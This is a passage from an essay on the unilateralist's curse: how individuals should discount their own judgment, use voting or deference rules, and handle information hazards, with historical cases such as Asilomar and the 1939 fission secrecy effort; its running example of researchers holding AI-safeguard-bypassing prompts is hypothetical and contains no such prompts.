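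Historical cases support this only in part. Australia's rabbits fit well, since dozens of earlier importations had done no great damage before one caused a disaster. The hydrogen bomb article involved a tail risk, but its subject was neither new nor weakly regulated, and a court injunction only delayed publication by some months. Leaks of government documents often meet none of the three conditions. Bostrom and colleagues point out that one media outlet's decision to publish is enough to make the information public, however many others decline. Punishing a leaker under secrecy laws does not undo the disclosure.

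Some cases meet all three conditions and still avoid the curse. In 1974, American microbiologists worried about the safety of recombinant DNA, a new technique for combining genes from different organisms. They agreed to stop the research until they could discuss the risks together, and Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar the following February. In contrast, *It Only Takes One* found too much solo action in experiments that included doctors, lawyers and judges, who work in heavily regulated professions. But those experiments used scenarios and games, without the later checks that Armstrong is counting on.

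Armstrong's more general description, of areas where society "has not pre-installed protective measures", fits these cases better than his three categories do. What matters most is whether anything can catch a mistake after the act and before the harm. In 2016 he wrote that "future—not current" artificial intelligence met all three conditions, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. He also thought small companies needed to worry less than large ones, because governments could more easily regulate a small company's product away after its release. That no longer holds for a small developer that releases open weights, since no regulator can recall the copies.

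## Correcting your own judgment before acting alone

Someone who recognises a unilateralist situation and still thinks acting would be good has to decide how far to trust that judgment. Suppose five AI researchers each hold the same collection of prompts that get past the safeguards of AI models. Any of them could post it online, which would help both people who build defences and people who want to misuse the models. Before anyone studies the question, posting is as likely to be good as bad, and anyone who studies it reaches the right answer 75% of the time. If you are one of the five and you conclude after studying it that posting would do good, your judgment on its own makes it 75% likely that posting is good.

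### Who else knew, and what they decided

The first step is to count the people who could already have acted. Here there appear to be four besides you, but there may be more. A sixth researcher may have decided years ago that collecting such prompts was a bad idea, and so never built a collection. Bostrom and colleagues point out that leaving such people out of a vote can skew it in favour of acting, and leaving them out of your count has the same effect.

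The next step is to find out why the others haven't acted. Your own judgment puts the odds at 3 to 1 in favour of posting. As in the fifteen-person example, each colleague who studied the question and decided against posting divides those odds by three, but a colleague who never considered it doesn't change them.

| Colleagues who judged and declined | Colleagues who never considered it | Chance that posting is good |
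|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 75% |
| 1 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 1 | 10% |
| 4 | 0 | 3.6% |

All five rows look the same from the outside, because in each one four people have the prompts and nobody has posted them. Their silence counts as evidence only when it reflects a judgment. A colleague who has never opened the file hasn't made a judgment, just like someone who has never heard of it.

Often you can't tell who has studied the question. If you think each of the four had a 50% chance of having studied it, and would have posted the prompts after concluding that posting was good, their silence lowers your estimate from 75% to 44%. Asking just one of them could change your decision. If she never studied the question, your estimate rises to 52%, and if she studied it and decided not to post, it falls to 27%.

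These figures assume that a colleague who favoured posting would have posted. If she would have lost her job for posting, her silence is much weaker evidence, as it was for the ten employees who might have been fired for a public warning. The figures also leave out the stakes. If the harm from a bad post would be more than three times the benefit of a good one, holding back is better even when there is a 75% chance that the post is good.

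### Imagining a vote and lowering the estimate

When you can't ask everybody, you can use one of the rules that Bostrom and colleagues propose, which is to take the step only if you judge that a majority of the people able to take it would vote for it. Nobody has to communicate, or even know who the others are.

In the example, the rule doesn't help if you know nothing about your colleagues' views. Your own favourable judgment is some evidence that posting is good, and therefore that they would think so too. The chance that at least three of the five would vote in favour, counting you, is 78%. Any of the others with a favourable judgment would reason in the same way and expect to win the vote, so they would all post, as under the naive rule. Bostrom and colleagues say the rule helps if the most optimistic people realise that they are the optimists. The quality of an imagined vote therefore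 depends on the information you use, such as who has declined, what your colleagues did in similar cases, and whether you are usually more permissive than they are.

The next step is to lower your estimate. Rosalsky (2025) reported for NPR that the economist Richard Thaler tells bidders to ask themselves, "if I win the auction, will I be happy?" The equivalent here is to imagine learning that you are the only one of the five who would post the prompts. If that would make you want to take them down, your estimate is too high. Thaler also advises bidding more cautiously when there are more bidders, and the best threshold for acting likewise rises with the size of the group.

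The threshold makes up for not knowing what the others think, so someone who has already lowered their estimate because two particular colleagues declined shouldn't lower it again for the same two people.

### An opponent, a smaller step and a date

The next check is to ask the best-informed person who disagrees with you for his reasons, since you already know he is against posting. If he mentions a fact you didn't know, perhaps that one of the prompts also works on a system that controls machinery, you may have to redo your assessment. If he has only weighed the same facts differently, his judgment should count as one vote, equal to yours. It is safest to choose someone who already has the information, since Bostrom and colleagues warn that sharing it may itself be the step in dispute.

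He may also help you find a version of the step you could take back, or one that at least leaves the larger decision open. You could describe the prompts, without sending them, to a few people who build defences and ask whether the prompts would be useful. If they say no, you have lost very little. But the smaller step has to actually be small. Everyone who receives the full collection could post it, so sending it privately to thirty people is probably riskier than it feels.

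Finally, it helps to set a date for the decision and write down beforehand what would change your mind. In the example, it would be sensible to post at the end of the month only if more of the people who have studied the question favour posting than oppose it, counting yourself once. This rule is exactly right if the stakes are even and everyone's judgment is independent and equally accurate, because favourable and unfavourable judgments then cancel out one for one.

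The date also guards against the opposite mistake of waiting indefinitely for more opinions, which may leave the job to someone who never does it. How long to wait depends on what you expect to learn and how much harm the delay could do. A month is reasonable if two colleagues have promised to look at the file, but much too long if people are already using the prompts to do harm.

### Whether people can reason this way

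Most of these checks depend on thinking about the decisive case, which experiments suggest people find surprisingly hard. In the classic demonstration, a game, you try to buy a company that is worth between 0 and 100 to its owner and 50% more to you. Only the owner knows the exact value. You make one offer, and the owner accepts if it is at least what the company is worth to them.

Most people offer between 50 and 75. They reason that the company is worth 50 on average, and so 75 to them, which makes an offer of 60 look profitable. But the owner accepts 60 only if the company is worth 60 or less. The companies you get at that price are worth 30 on average to the owner and 45 to you, so you lose 15 on average. Every positive offer below 100 loses money on average for the same reason, so the best offer is zero.

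Perhaps people fail to think about the owner's point of view. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (Charness and Levin, 2009) tested this by removing the owner. Subjects at UC Santa Barbara made a bid and then turned over one of 100 face-down cards, buying it if the bid covered its value. They still bid between 29 and 39 on average, depending on the version, and bid zero only 8% to 40% of the time. When every card was worth either 0 or 99, the share of correct bids rose to between 30% and 60%. Charness and Levin then offered 86 other people the same choices as plain lotteries, such as a choice between a certain zero and an even chance of winning 49.5 or losing 99. About 80% chose correctly. Most people could see that the gamble was bad once someone had worked out the possible results of each bid for them.

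Holt and Sherman found in 1994 that the same mistake can also make people too timid. They varied the range of values in the company game and had a computer play the owner. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) compares Holt and Sherman's results with the theory.

| Company's value to its owner | Best bid | Bid by someone who ignores what acceptance reveals | Average actual bid |
|---|---|---|---|
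| 1.50 to 6.00 | 3.00 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| 1.00 to 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.03 |
| 0.50 to 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

In the last row people bid too little. A higher bid would have won them the more valuable companies, but someone who assumes that every company is worth the average doesn't notice this gain. A person with a veto can make much the same mistake by refusing without asking why everybody else agreed.

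The most useful experiment here is in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (Esponda and Vespa 2012, published 2014). Each subject voted with two computers on the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten red and blue balls, and won $2 if the majority was right. The subject knew how many balls of each colour were in the jar, while the computers were given the colour of the drawn ball. If it was red, both voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a probability the subject knew, and otherwise voted red.

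The subject's vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they can disagree only if the ball is blue. The best vote is therefore always blue, even if nine of the ten balls are red. After more than 40 rounds, 79% of subjects hadn't worked this out, compared with 50% of those who saw the result of every round.

Esponda and Vespa then let other subjects see the computers' votes before casting their own, and only 22% failed. People who saw one red vote and one blue vote could readily infer that the ball was blue. But when the same people had to advise somebody who would vote without seeing the computers' votes, 79% got it wrong. Most of them could draw the right conclusion only after seeing the votes, not by imagining them.

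I think this is the best argument for asking your colleagues what they decided. If you email them and they say they declined to act, you no longer have to imagine their refusal, and most people know how to interpret an actual one.

An earlier experiment on juries is more encouraging. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, set up juries of three and six people, some needing a majority to convict and some a unanimous vote. Under unanimity, many jurors voted to convict even when their own evidence pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory of the decisive vote predicts. But the theory also predicts that unanimous juries will convict more innocent defendants than majority juries do, and in the experiment they convicted fewer. Esponda and Vespa also suspect that some of these jurors reached the right vote for the wrong reason, perhaps voting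 to convict only to avoid being the one who decides.

### Experience, explanations and prompts

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence comes from companies bidding for American offshore oil. Charness and Levin report that a 1987 study by Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that firms made money on average, but that most would have earned more by cutting all their bids by a constant factor. For many firms the difference was hundreds of millions of dollars. A 2003 study of federal auctions by Hendricks and others found that firms bid much as rational bidders would.

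Oil companies can learn to avoid the winner's curse because they bid repeatedly, but this skill often doesn't transfer to unfamiliar settings. Construction managers who bid for contracts for a living did no better than students in a laboratory auction, according to a 1989 study that Cohen and Li describe. Charness and Levin similarly cite evidence that experienced traders who avoid the curse in a familiar role often fall for it in an unfamiliar one. Few people ever post a dangerous file or leak a secret document, so someone considering it is, at best, as well prepared as the managers in the laboratory.

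Explanations help somewhat. More detailed instructions with worked examples raised the share of correct bids in Charness and Levin's 100-card game by 18 or 19 percentage points. Esponda and Vespa first tried hints. They asked subjects what colour the ball must be if the computers disagreed, and then whether a subject's own vote could change the result when the ball was red. The first question led one of the 76 people who had been voting wrongly to vote correctly, and the second led five to do so. A full written explanation worked much better, raising the share who voted correctly from 28% to 57% among those who had played without feedback, and from 52% to 62% among the rest. Even so, some people had only memorised the answer. In the round that matched the explanation, 75% voted correctly, but many of them failed when the experimenters swapped the colours.

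Changing how people see the problem may do more than explaining it. Esponda and Vespa (2024), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, compared the usual presentation of several problems, including auctions, with a version that draws attention to the cases in which the person's choice matters. People chose differently in the two versions, and this difference accounted for a large part of the classic mistakes. This is a good reason to ask yourself the narrower question, "Given that none of the others will do this, should I?"

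Other changes help for reasons that are less clear. The main finding of a working paper by Fu, Grant and colleagues (2025), *The Impact of Language on Decision-Making*, is that auction winners suffer less from the winner's curse in a foreign language. In *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022), people who overbid for a prize of uncertain value stopped overbidding in an equivalent auction where the uncertainty was about a probability. That might be a reason to ask how likely a step is to do good before asking how much good it would do, although nobody seems to have tried this with decisions that affect other people.

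It is also unsafe to rely on a chatbot's reasoning without checking it. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025), language models bidding against each other in sealed-bid auctions suffered from the winner's curse too. The winner lost 2.54 on average with four bidders and 5.55 with seven. Today's models are far more capable and may well do better.

### How the checks fail

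People can go through every check and still get the answer they wanted. The imagined vote is the easiest to get wrong, because people tend to think others share their view. Bostrom and colleagues expect the rule to reduce the curse somewhat even then, as long as the people most eager to act have some idea that they are unusual. You can easily test your own predictions by writing down how you think each colleague would vote and then asking one of them. If you were wrong about that colleague, you are probably wrong about some of the others.

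Consulting only allies helps even less. Suppose a friend who shares most of your assumptions would agree with you 95% of the time if you were right and 85% if you were wrong. His agreement would raise your confidence from 75% to only 77%, though it would probably feel like much more.

A subtler mistake is to keep asking until somebody agrees. If posting the prompts is a bad idea, and you ask your four colleagues one at a time, there is a 68% chance that at least one will say it's a good one. If you stop at the first yes, you can tell yourself that you sought a second opinion and it supported you. But if the first three said no and the fourth said yes, the count is two in favour and three against, which puts the chance that posting is good at 25%. You can avoid this mistake by deciding whom to ask before you start and counting every answer.

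The hardest mistake to catch is treating every case as the exception. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them, and many people are glad he didn't hold one. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the voters might properly include outsiders, many of whom would have wanted the papers published. That may be right in Ellsberg's case, but anyone who chooses the voters after working out how they would vote can get whatever result they want. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest that people may remember solo acts that turned out well more readily than those that turned out badly.

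It helps to keep a record of the times you decided the usual caution didn't apply. If you decided that nearly every time the question came up, you have in effect been following the naive rule. A good exception should rest on something another person could confirm, such as the fact that none of the other four researchers has ever opened the file.

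## Whom to consult and whose refusal should count

Someone who checks a decision alone can always find a reason to treat it as an exception, so it helps if everyone in the group follows the same rule. Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity, under which anyone acting for the common good in a unilateralist situation should act or block alone less often, by enough to cancel the curse. They count the curse as cancelled if a group whose members all followed this policy would, on average, take the right number of steps. A group can therefore follow the principle perfectly and still get a particular case wrong.

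### Three ways to follow the principle

The most obvious way is to talk. The five researchers with the same collection of prompts could share what they know about its likely uses, and they might end up agreeing. Bostrom and colleagues call this a first line of defence but don't expect it to be enough. People may not know who else could act, talking takes time, and people often still disagree after hearing the same facts and arguments.

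People who can't talk to each other can instead adjust their beliefs by asking what it would mean if nobody else wanted to act. In theory, taking other people's views seriously should remove disagreement, because the mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people who start from the same beliefs, and who all know one another's conclusions, can't disagree. Real people start from different beliefs and seldom learn each other's honest conclusions, so they usually can't make the full adjustment.

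The remaining way is moral deference, which means acting on a group's decision while keeping your own opinion. Bostrom and colleagues suggest the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". Their simplest example is a rule that only the tallest person able to take the step may decide whether to take it. This cancels the curse because height is unrelated to optimism, so the person who decides is no more likely than anyone else to have overestimated the step's value. But the rule doesn't protect against that person's own mistakes, and hardly anyone would accept it.

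Moral deference is hard for someone who is sure the step is good. In a note to the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues compare their reasoning to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's justification of authority. Raz held that you should normally accept an authority if following its directives would make you better at doing what you already have reason to do. A researcher who wants to do good can serve that aim by following a vote among her colleagues if she knows the vote is right more often than she is.

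One of the three norms that Bostrom and colleagues offer for practical use is to defer to existing laws and customs, provided that the curse would disappear if everybody did so. People already accept many of these, including informal ones such as journals' agreements to screen papers for dangerous content. Armstrong points out that institutions designed for other purposes can also counter the curse. For example, countries that negotiate over pollution have to share information and estimates, and they usually reach a deal that every powerful country at least grudgingly accepts.

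This norm fails where no common institution exists. If every researcher obeyed only her own country's law on publishing dangerous findings, the most permissive country would decide for the whole world. Existing institutions can also be biased.

Another norm is to press for a majority vote among the people able to take the step, follow the result and encourage the others to follow it. If no vote is possible, the last norm is to rely on an imagined one. Bostrom and colleagues expect the best policy to combine these norms, depending on existing laws and how easily people can communicate.

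### Comparing the rules

The table shows how often five people would take a step worth −1 and a step worth +1 under different rules. Their errors are independent and follow the same bell curve as before.

| Rule for five people | Bad step (−1) goes ahead | Good step (+1) goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may act on a positive estimate | 57.8% | over 99.9% |
| Anyone may act, but only on an estimate above 1 | 10.9% | 96.9% |
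| One person, named in advance, decides | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Three of the five must agree | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| The five average their estimates | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Four of the five must agree | 0.3% | 81.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42.2% |

A majority vote leads to good actions as often as the threshold does, and to fewer than a third as many bad ones. Letting one named person decide is worse than either because it ignores four of the five judgments, but it needs no calculation and is far safer than letting anyone act alone.

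Voting does only slightly worse than averaging, which matters because voters need only say yes or no, while averaging requires each person to put a number on the step's value, often a hard thing to do honestly. Sandberg, who helped devise the argument, reaches a similar ranking in *Unilateralist* (2012), a mailing-list post that measures how much each rule loses compared with perfect knowledge, across steps of every value. One person alone loses about half as much as five people following the naive rule. A shared threshold halves the loss again, a majority vote halves it once more, and averaging adds only a slight improvement.

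Sandberg advises people to talk and decide jointly if they can. If they can't, each should work out how a rational person would take the others into account. If that is too complicated, they should pick one person at random to decide, and if that is impossible, they should defer to a real or imagined consensus. Sandberg adds that he doesn't intuitively like his own conclusion, because he would rather strike out "gloriously individually".

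Voting has these advantages only if the voters make different mistakes. If all five make the same mistake, the bad step goes ahead 15.9% of the time under every rule in the table except the threshold rule.

### Why a veto for everyone brings the curse back

If a cautious group goes ahead only when nobody objects, its most pessimistic member decides. With this unilateral blocking, shown in the last row of the table, the five almost never take the bad step, but they miss the good one 57.8% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the problem with the Norse myth of Baldr, a god whom the underworld would release if everything in the world wept for him. Everything did except one giantess, so he stayed there.

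Their political example is the United Nations Security Council. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto any resolution that isn't procedural. In the Council's early years, the Soviet Union often used its veto to block new members from joining the UN. More recently, the United States has blocked resolutions criticising Israel, while Russia and China have blocked resolutions on the war in Syria.

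Many of these vetoes presumably served national interests, and the curse doesn't explain those. But governments often defend a veto by appealing to the common good. In 2011, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would hinder peace talks. Even five well-meaning governments would block too much if each vetoed whatever it judged slightly harmful.

Under the principle of conformity, people with a veto should use it less readily. Suppose each of the five blocks a step only if they estimate its value below −1. The good step then goes ahead 89.1% of the time instead of 42.2%, and the bad one still goes ahead only 3.1% of the time. Someone with mild doubts should state them and let the step proceed.

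A demanding rule does make sense if most proposals are bad. Suppose five people vote according to their own estimates without allowing for how rare good steps are. Requiring four votes is better than requiring three if steps worth −1 are more than about five times as common as steps worth +1. Requiring all five is better than requiring four only if bad steps are at least about 150 times as common. A group that wants to be careful should therefore usually require a large majority rather than give everyone a veto.

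### Who belongs in the vote

Voting norms give a vote to everyone able to take the step. They are often easy to identify, but may not be a fair sample of the people who considered it. Suppose ten researchers consider collecting dangerous prompts, and the five who think nobody should ever post them decide not to collect any. The other five may then vote 5–0 in favour of posting, although the ten were evenly split. Anyone who gave up the ability to act because they judged the step harmful should also have a vote.

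There is also a moral case for including the people whom the step would affect. Bostrom and colleagues imagine that three people could take a step and two of them want to, but nearly all of the millions of others who would live with the consequences think it would do harm. It seems wrong for two people to outvote the millions.

The people a step would affect may know little about what it would do, and counting their votes can make the decision less reliable. Suppose five experts are each right 75% of the time. A majority of them is then right about 90% of the time. If ten people who can only guess also vote, the majority is right about 75% of the time, no better than one expert. Bostrom and colleagues mention a minimum level of competence as one possible condition for voting.

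Outsiders usually know better than experts do how much a harm would matter to them, so a group might let experts judge the likely effects and let outsiders judge how much those effects matter.

A vote among the people able to act can be only as good as their aims, so it also matters whether they share the public's interests. In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues imagine a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could wreck it by withdrawing. If the bosses sincerely thought the cartel served the common good, the principle of conformity would require each of them to stay in, and everyone else would be worse off.

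Some people want a vote but won't accept the result. In one example, four of five nations agree to be bound by a vote on geoengineering, and the fifth wants to take part but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be unfair for the fifth nation to influence the others' decisions without making the same sacrifice. Excluding it from the vote would also give it a reason to agree to be bound.

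If four of the five people in the table obey a majority vote and the fifth acts on any positive estimate, the bad step goes ahead about 17% of the time instead of 3.1%. The group would gain more from getting the fifth to accept the vote than from improving the voting procedure. The others should hear his reasons even if he has no vote, because his information is as good as anyone's.

Bostrom and colleagues don't specify who should vote, so each group has to decide this for itself before anyone knows how the potential voters would vote.

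### When asking gives the secret away

Sometimes you can't consult people without revealing the information whose release is in question. Suppose a few HIV researchers learn how to make the virus spread through the air and wonder whether to publish. Outsiders can't judge the question without knowing about the discovery, and telling them would amount to publishing it.

In a note to the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining that the outsiders already know the secret, and asking whether they would vote to release it in the real world, where hardly anyone knows it. The vote has to be about the real world because, if everyone already knew the secret, publishing it would change nothing and nobody would have much reason to object.

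An imagined vote is easy to get wrong, though, and a trusted intermediary can often hold a real one. Each person who has the secret tells her privately whether they would release it and whether they have studied the question, and she reports the totals. She can do this without knowing the secret, as long as she has enough of a description to be sure that everyone means the same one. In the table, counting votes does almost as well as pooling full estimates, so the group loses little, but it has to trust her to count honestly and keep quiet. The best choice may be somebody who already knows the secret and doesn't want to release it, because consulting her doesn't increase the number of people who could.

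Even a vague question can reveal something, because news that a method exists may send people looking for it. Withholding material is also safer than sharing it with people who promise to be careful. By 1971 Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), had made hybrid viruses that he thought might be hazardous. James Watson, then director of the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, pressed him for samples. Lewis wanted recipients to acknowledge the risk and follow precautions. The NIH came to support a signed agreement to this effect, but a number of researchers did not comply, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991), a history by a former NIH director.

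### What groups do with what they hear

All this assumes that people make sensible use of one another's information. Bougheas, Nieboer and Sefton (2015), in *Risk taking and information aggregation in groups*, tested this with 180 students at Nottingham. A student volunteer picked one of two three-card packs without looking, so nobody knew which pack was in use. The good pack had two black cards and one red, and the bad pack had two red and one black. Each student privately drew a card, put it back and chose how much of £10 to invest, knowing that the investment would pay off only if the pack was good.

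The students then formed groups of three. Some groups could chat freely on their computers. In the others, each person could only report the colour of their card, and almost everyone did so truthfully. Each student then invested again for the group, with the computer picking one of the three choices to count for everybody, and then one last time for themselves alone.

The most revealing cases were students who heard about one black card and one red. These cancel out, so the students should have left their investment unchanged. Of the 34 who could chat, 20 changed their investment, and 15 of those moved away from what their own card suggested. Of the 32 who could only report colours, 17 changed theirs, about equally often in each direction. Free discussion led students to give too little weight to their own evidence, but reporting only colours didn't. This is a reason to use an intermediary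 who passes on only votes.

Discussion also produced agreement that didn't last. All three members chose the same investment in 14 of the 27 groups that chatted, compared with 6 of the 30 that didn't, although nobody gained anything by agreeing. When the students who had chatted chose again for themselves, only one of the 27 groups was still unanimous. Their choices remained more alike than chance would explain, so Bougheas and colleagues conclude that the students had been partly persuaded and had partly just gone along with the group.

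Moral deference requires going along with a group despite private disagreement, so the result is partly encouraging. But it also means that apparent unanimity after a discussion is poor evidence that everyone agrees. A group can guard against this by having each member write down a judgment before the discussion.

The experiment took place under favorable conditions, since the students shared the same payoff and knew exactly where everyone's information came from. Other experiments have found the opposite bias. Bougheas and colleagues note that, in a 1990 study by McKelvey and Page, people were slow to move away from their private information when they received public information.

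### Asilomar, a pause that held

The best-known case of scientists consulting each other before a risky step began with one person's objection. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine bacterial DNA with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz hoped to copy the combined DNA in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. After she described the plan at a summer course, Robert Pollack, one of the teachers, phoned Berg and told him he thought it was dangerous.

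Pollack's objection led Berg to consult other scientists, including virologists at the NIH. Some of them thought nobody should do certain experiments until they knew more. Berg postponed the experiment that autumn. He later wrote that several scientists had feared the bacteria might escape and cause cancer in people.

The technique soon became much easier to use, and postponing one experiment was no longer enough. In June 1973 scientists at a conference in New Hampshire voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into it, and the Academy turned to Berg. He met with six colleagues in April 1974, and in July the group called on scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment, which might have spread toxins, antibiotic resistance or the genes of tumour viruses. The pause was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them. The group also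 proposed an international meeting for early 1975.

Many scientists objected to the recombinant DNA pause, but everyone observed it, according to both the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* and Berg and Singer's *The recombinant DNA controversy* (1995). Berg and Maxine Singer helped organise the process, so they aren't neutral witnesses.

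Several things made restraint easier than it usually is:

- The pause covered only two kinds of experiment, and scientists knew that a meeting would soon reconsider it.
- The people who called for it also gave up such experiments themselves, and the Academy endorsed the call.
- The NIH paid for the great majority of the research and could withdraw its support. The National Library of Medicine gives this, along with a sense of professional duty, as a reason why scientists went on regulating themselves afterwards.
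- Scientists earned credit by publishing, so a secret experiment would have brought little reward.
- They feared that the alternative was worse. Berg wrote, in a passage that appears in *Trust in Science*, an article on a later proposal to ban the editing of inheritable human genes, that researchers worried a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions".

Nobody knows how much each of these mattered. Most depended on a small professional community with a common funder, which many unilateralist situations lack.

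About 150 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They disagreed sharply over which experiments were dangerous, but a lone dissenter could still have some influence. When a working group on viruses proposed fairly relaxed rules, Andrew Lewis alone wrote a minority report asking for safer methods first. A day later the group issued a unanimous statement somewhat closer to his position.

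On the last night the organisers drafted a statement that most research should resume under safeguards, with some experiments still off limits. Berg called for a show of hands the next day, and only four or five people voted against it. They included Watson, who had signed the call for the pause. If every participant had held a veto, the conference would have ended without an agreement. Fredrickson reports that an NIH committee adopted the statement the following day as interim rules for federally funded laboratories.

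Critics of the Asilomar conference have mostly objected to the choice of voters. Berg chose the guests himself, inviting leading molecular biologists, a few lawyers and 16 journalists. Science for the People, an activist group, sent an open letter saying that the public had to take part in such decisions, but the conference never formally discussed it. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, regrets the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist and campaigner against biological weapons, who could have explained how people might misuse the technique on purpose. Although the public was left out, town meetings, lawsuits and bills in Congress followed for years.

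The pause is good evidence that scientists can restrain themselves, but it probably didn't prevent a disaster. Berg and Singer write that researchers have since done millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. According to the magazine Distillations, Watson later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response". That judgment relies on hindsight, since in 1974 nobody had the evidence to rule out the danger. The delay was also short, and the rules loosened as evidence came in.

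Restraint was harder once there was money to be made. Yi (2025) reports in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the pause was still in force. After Asilomar, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new safety rules in the commercial race to clone the insulin gene. Berg came to doubt that scientists could repeat Asilomar, according to InsideHook's *Revisiting the Conference That Shaped Genetic Engineering*, which cites his 2008 essay.

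## Deciding whether to publish a dangerous finding

The scientists who paused before Asilomar postponed experiments, but a researcher who already has a dangerous result can only decide whether to withhold it.

### Why publication fits the curse

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguishes several kinds, the most obvious being detailed data, such as a blueprint for a hydrogen bomb. A general idea can be enough for people able to work out the details, and sometimes it helps them just to learn that something can be done. Even repeating what is already public can be risky, because someone who wants to do harm has countless methods to consider, and experts who publicly worry about one help them choose. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett et al., 2018) gives the example of al-Qaeda, which started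 a biological weapons programme after noticing how much bioterrorism worried the United States.

Clumsy attempts to keep a finding secret can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

Publication fits the unilateralist's curse closely, since a single author can release a finding and readers can't unlearn it. Fear of losing their jobs restrains many whistleblowers, but researchers are usually rewarded for publishing. Lewis and colleagues remark that universities seldom give tenure for papers that researchers choose not to publish, so a researcher who is unsure has a career reason to decide that the benefits outweigh the risks.

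### The fission papers

In January 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, heard that scientists had split the uranium atom. He had worried about a nuclear chain reaction for more than five years, and he wanted physicists outside the dictatorships to keep the subject to themselves. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered "Nuts!", as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*. Both men thought they were being conservative, Fermi by playing down the possibility of a chain reaction and Szilard by assuming that one would happen.

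On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was working on fission. In his recollections, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard says he proposed that nobody publish if fission turned out to release the neutrons needed for a chain reaction. Weart described a vaguer letter, in which Szilard wrote that steps to prevent publication might be needed and that he would cable if any were agreed on. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie on other business and mentioned that he was studying fission, but didn't bring up secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published the finding that fission releases neutrons.

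The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. Fermi hated withholding it, but when Szilard and Edward Teller outvoted him, he asked the journal *Physical Review* to delay the paper. Then the French article appeared, and Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, and that number determined whether a chain reaction was possible.

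At the end of March, Szilard's friends finally cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Laboratories would send their papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate privately in America, Britain, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists and a rival group in Washington supported the plan. Joliot-Curie refused, and on 22 April his group published an estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

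One laboratory had defeated everyone else's restraint, as the curse predicts, though Joliot-Curie's motives were mixed. He and his colleagues believed in open science, and they thought that a bomb was many years away and that private manuscripts would reach Germany anyway. They also feared that a rival would publish first and cost them the money to develop nuclear power. As far as they knew, the secrecy plan came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia, and they found it hard to believe that everyone would stick to it. Weart suggests that they might have taken it more seriously from Fermi or Niels Bohr.

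Over the next year Szilard held back a paper of his own and pressed others to do the same. His most important success was probably keeping secret a measurement by Fermi and Herbert Anderson, which showed that carbon would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish it, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, also asked him to keep the figure secret. German physicists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and relied on a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of.

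In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published a step towards making plutonium without realizing that it had anything to do with fission. Other scientists protested, some from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, was already writing to journal editors to propose that they send him potentially sensitive papers. He would circulate these among a few colleagues, and the group would decide whether to print them. Within weeks American journals had stopped publishing sensitive work on fission. The arrangement was voluntary, and according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account of the bomb project, it was still nominally in force in June 1945.

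Breit's scheme had several advantages over Szilard's. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through one editor's office, so the scheme could catch papers whose authors saw no danger in them. It also protected authors' credit, because Breit told editors that he expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgment of the authors' public spirit. Fewer people had to agree, because scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission when the war began. The war had also changed minds. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote to Breit that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier.

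### Two flu papers and a horsepox virus

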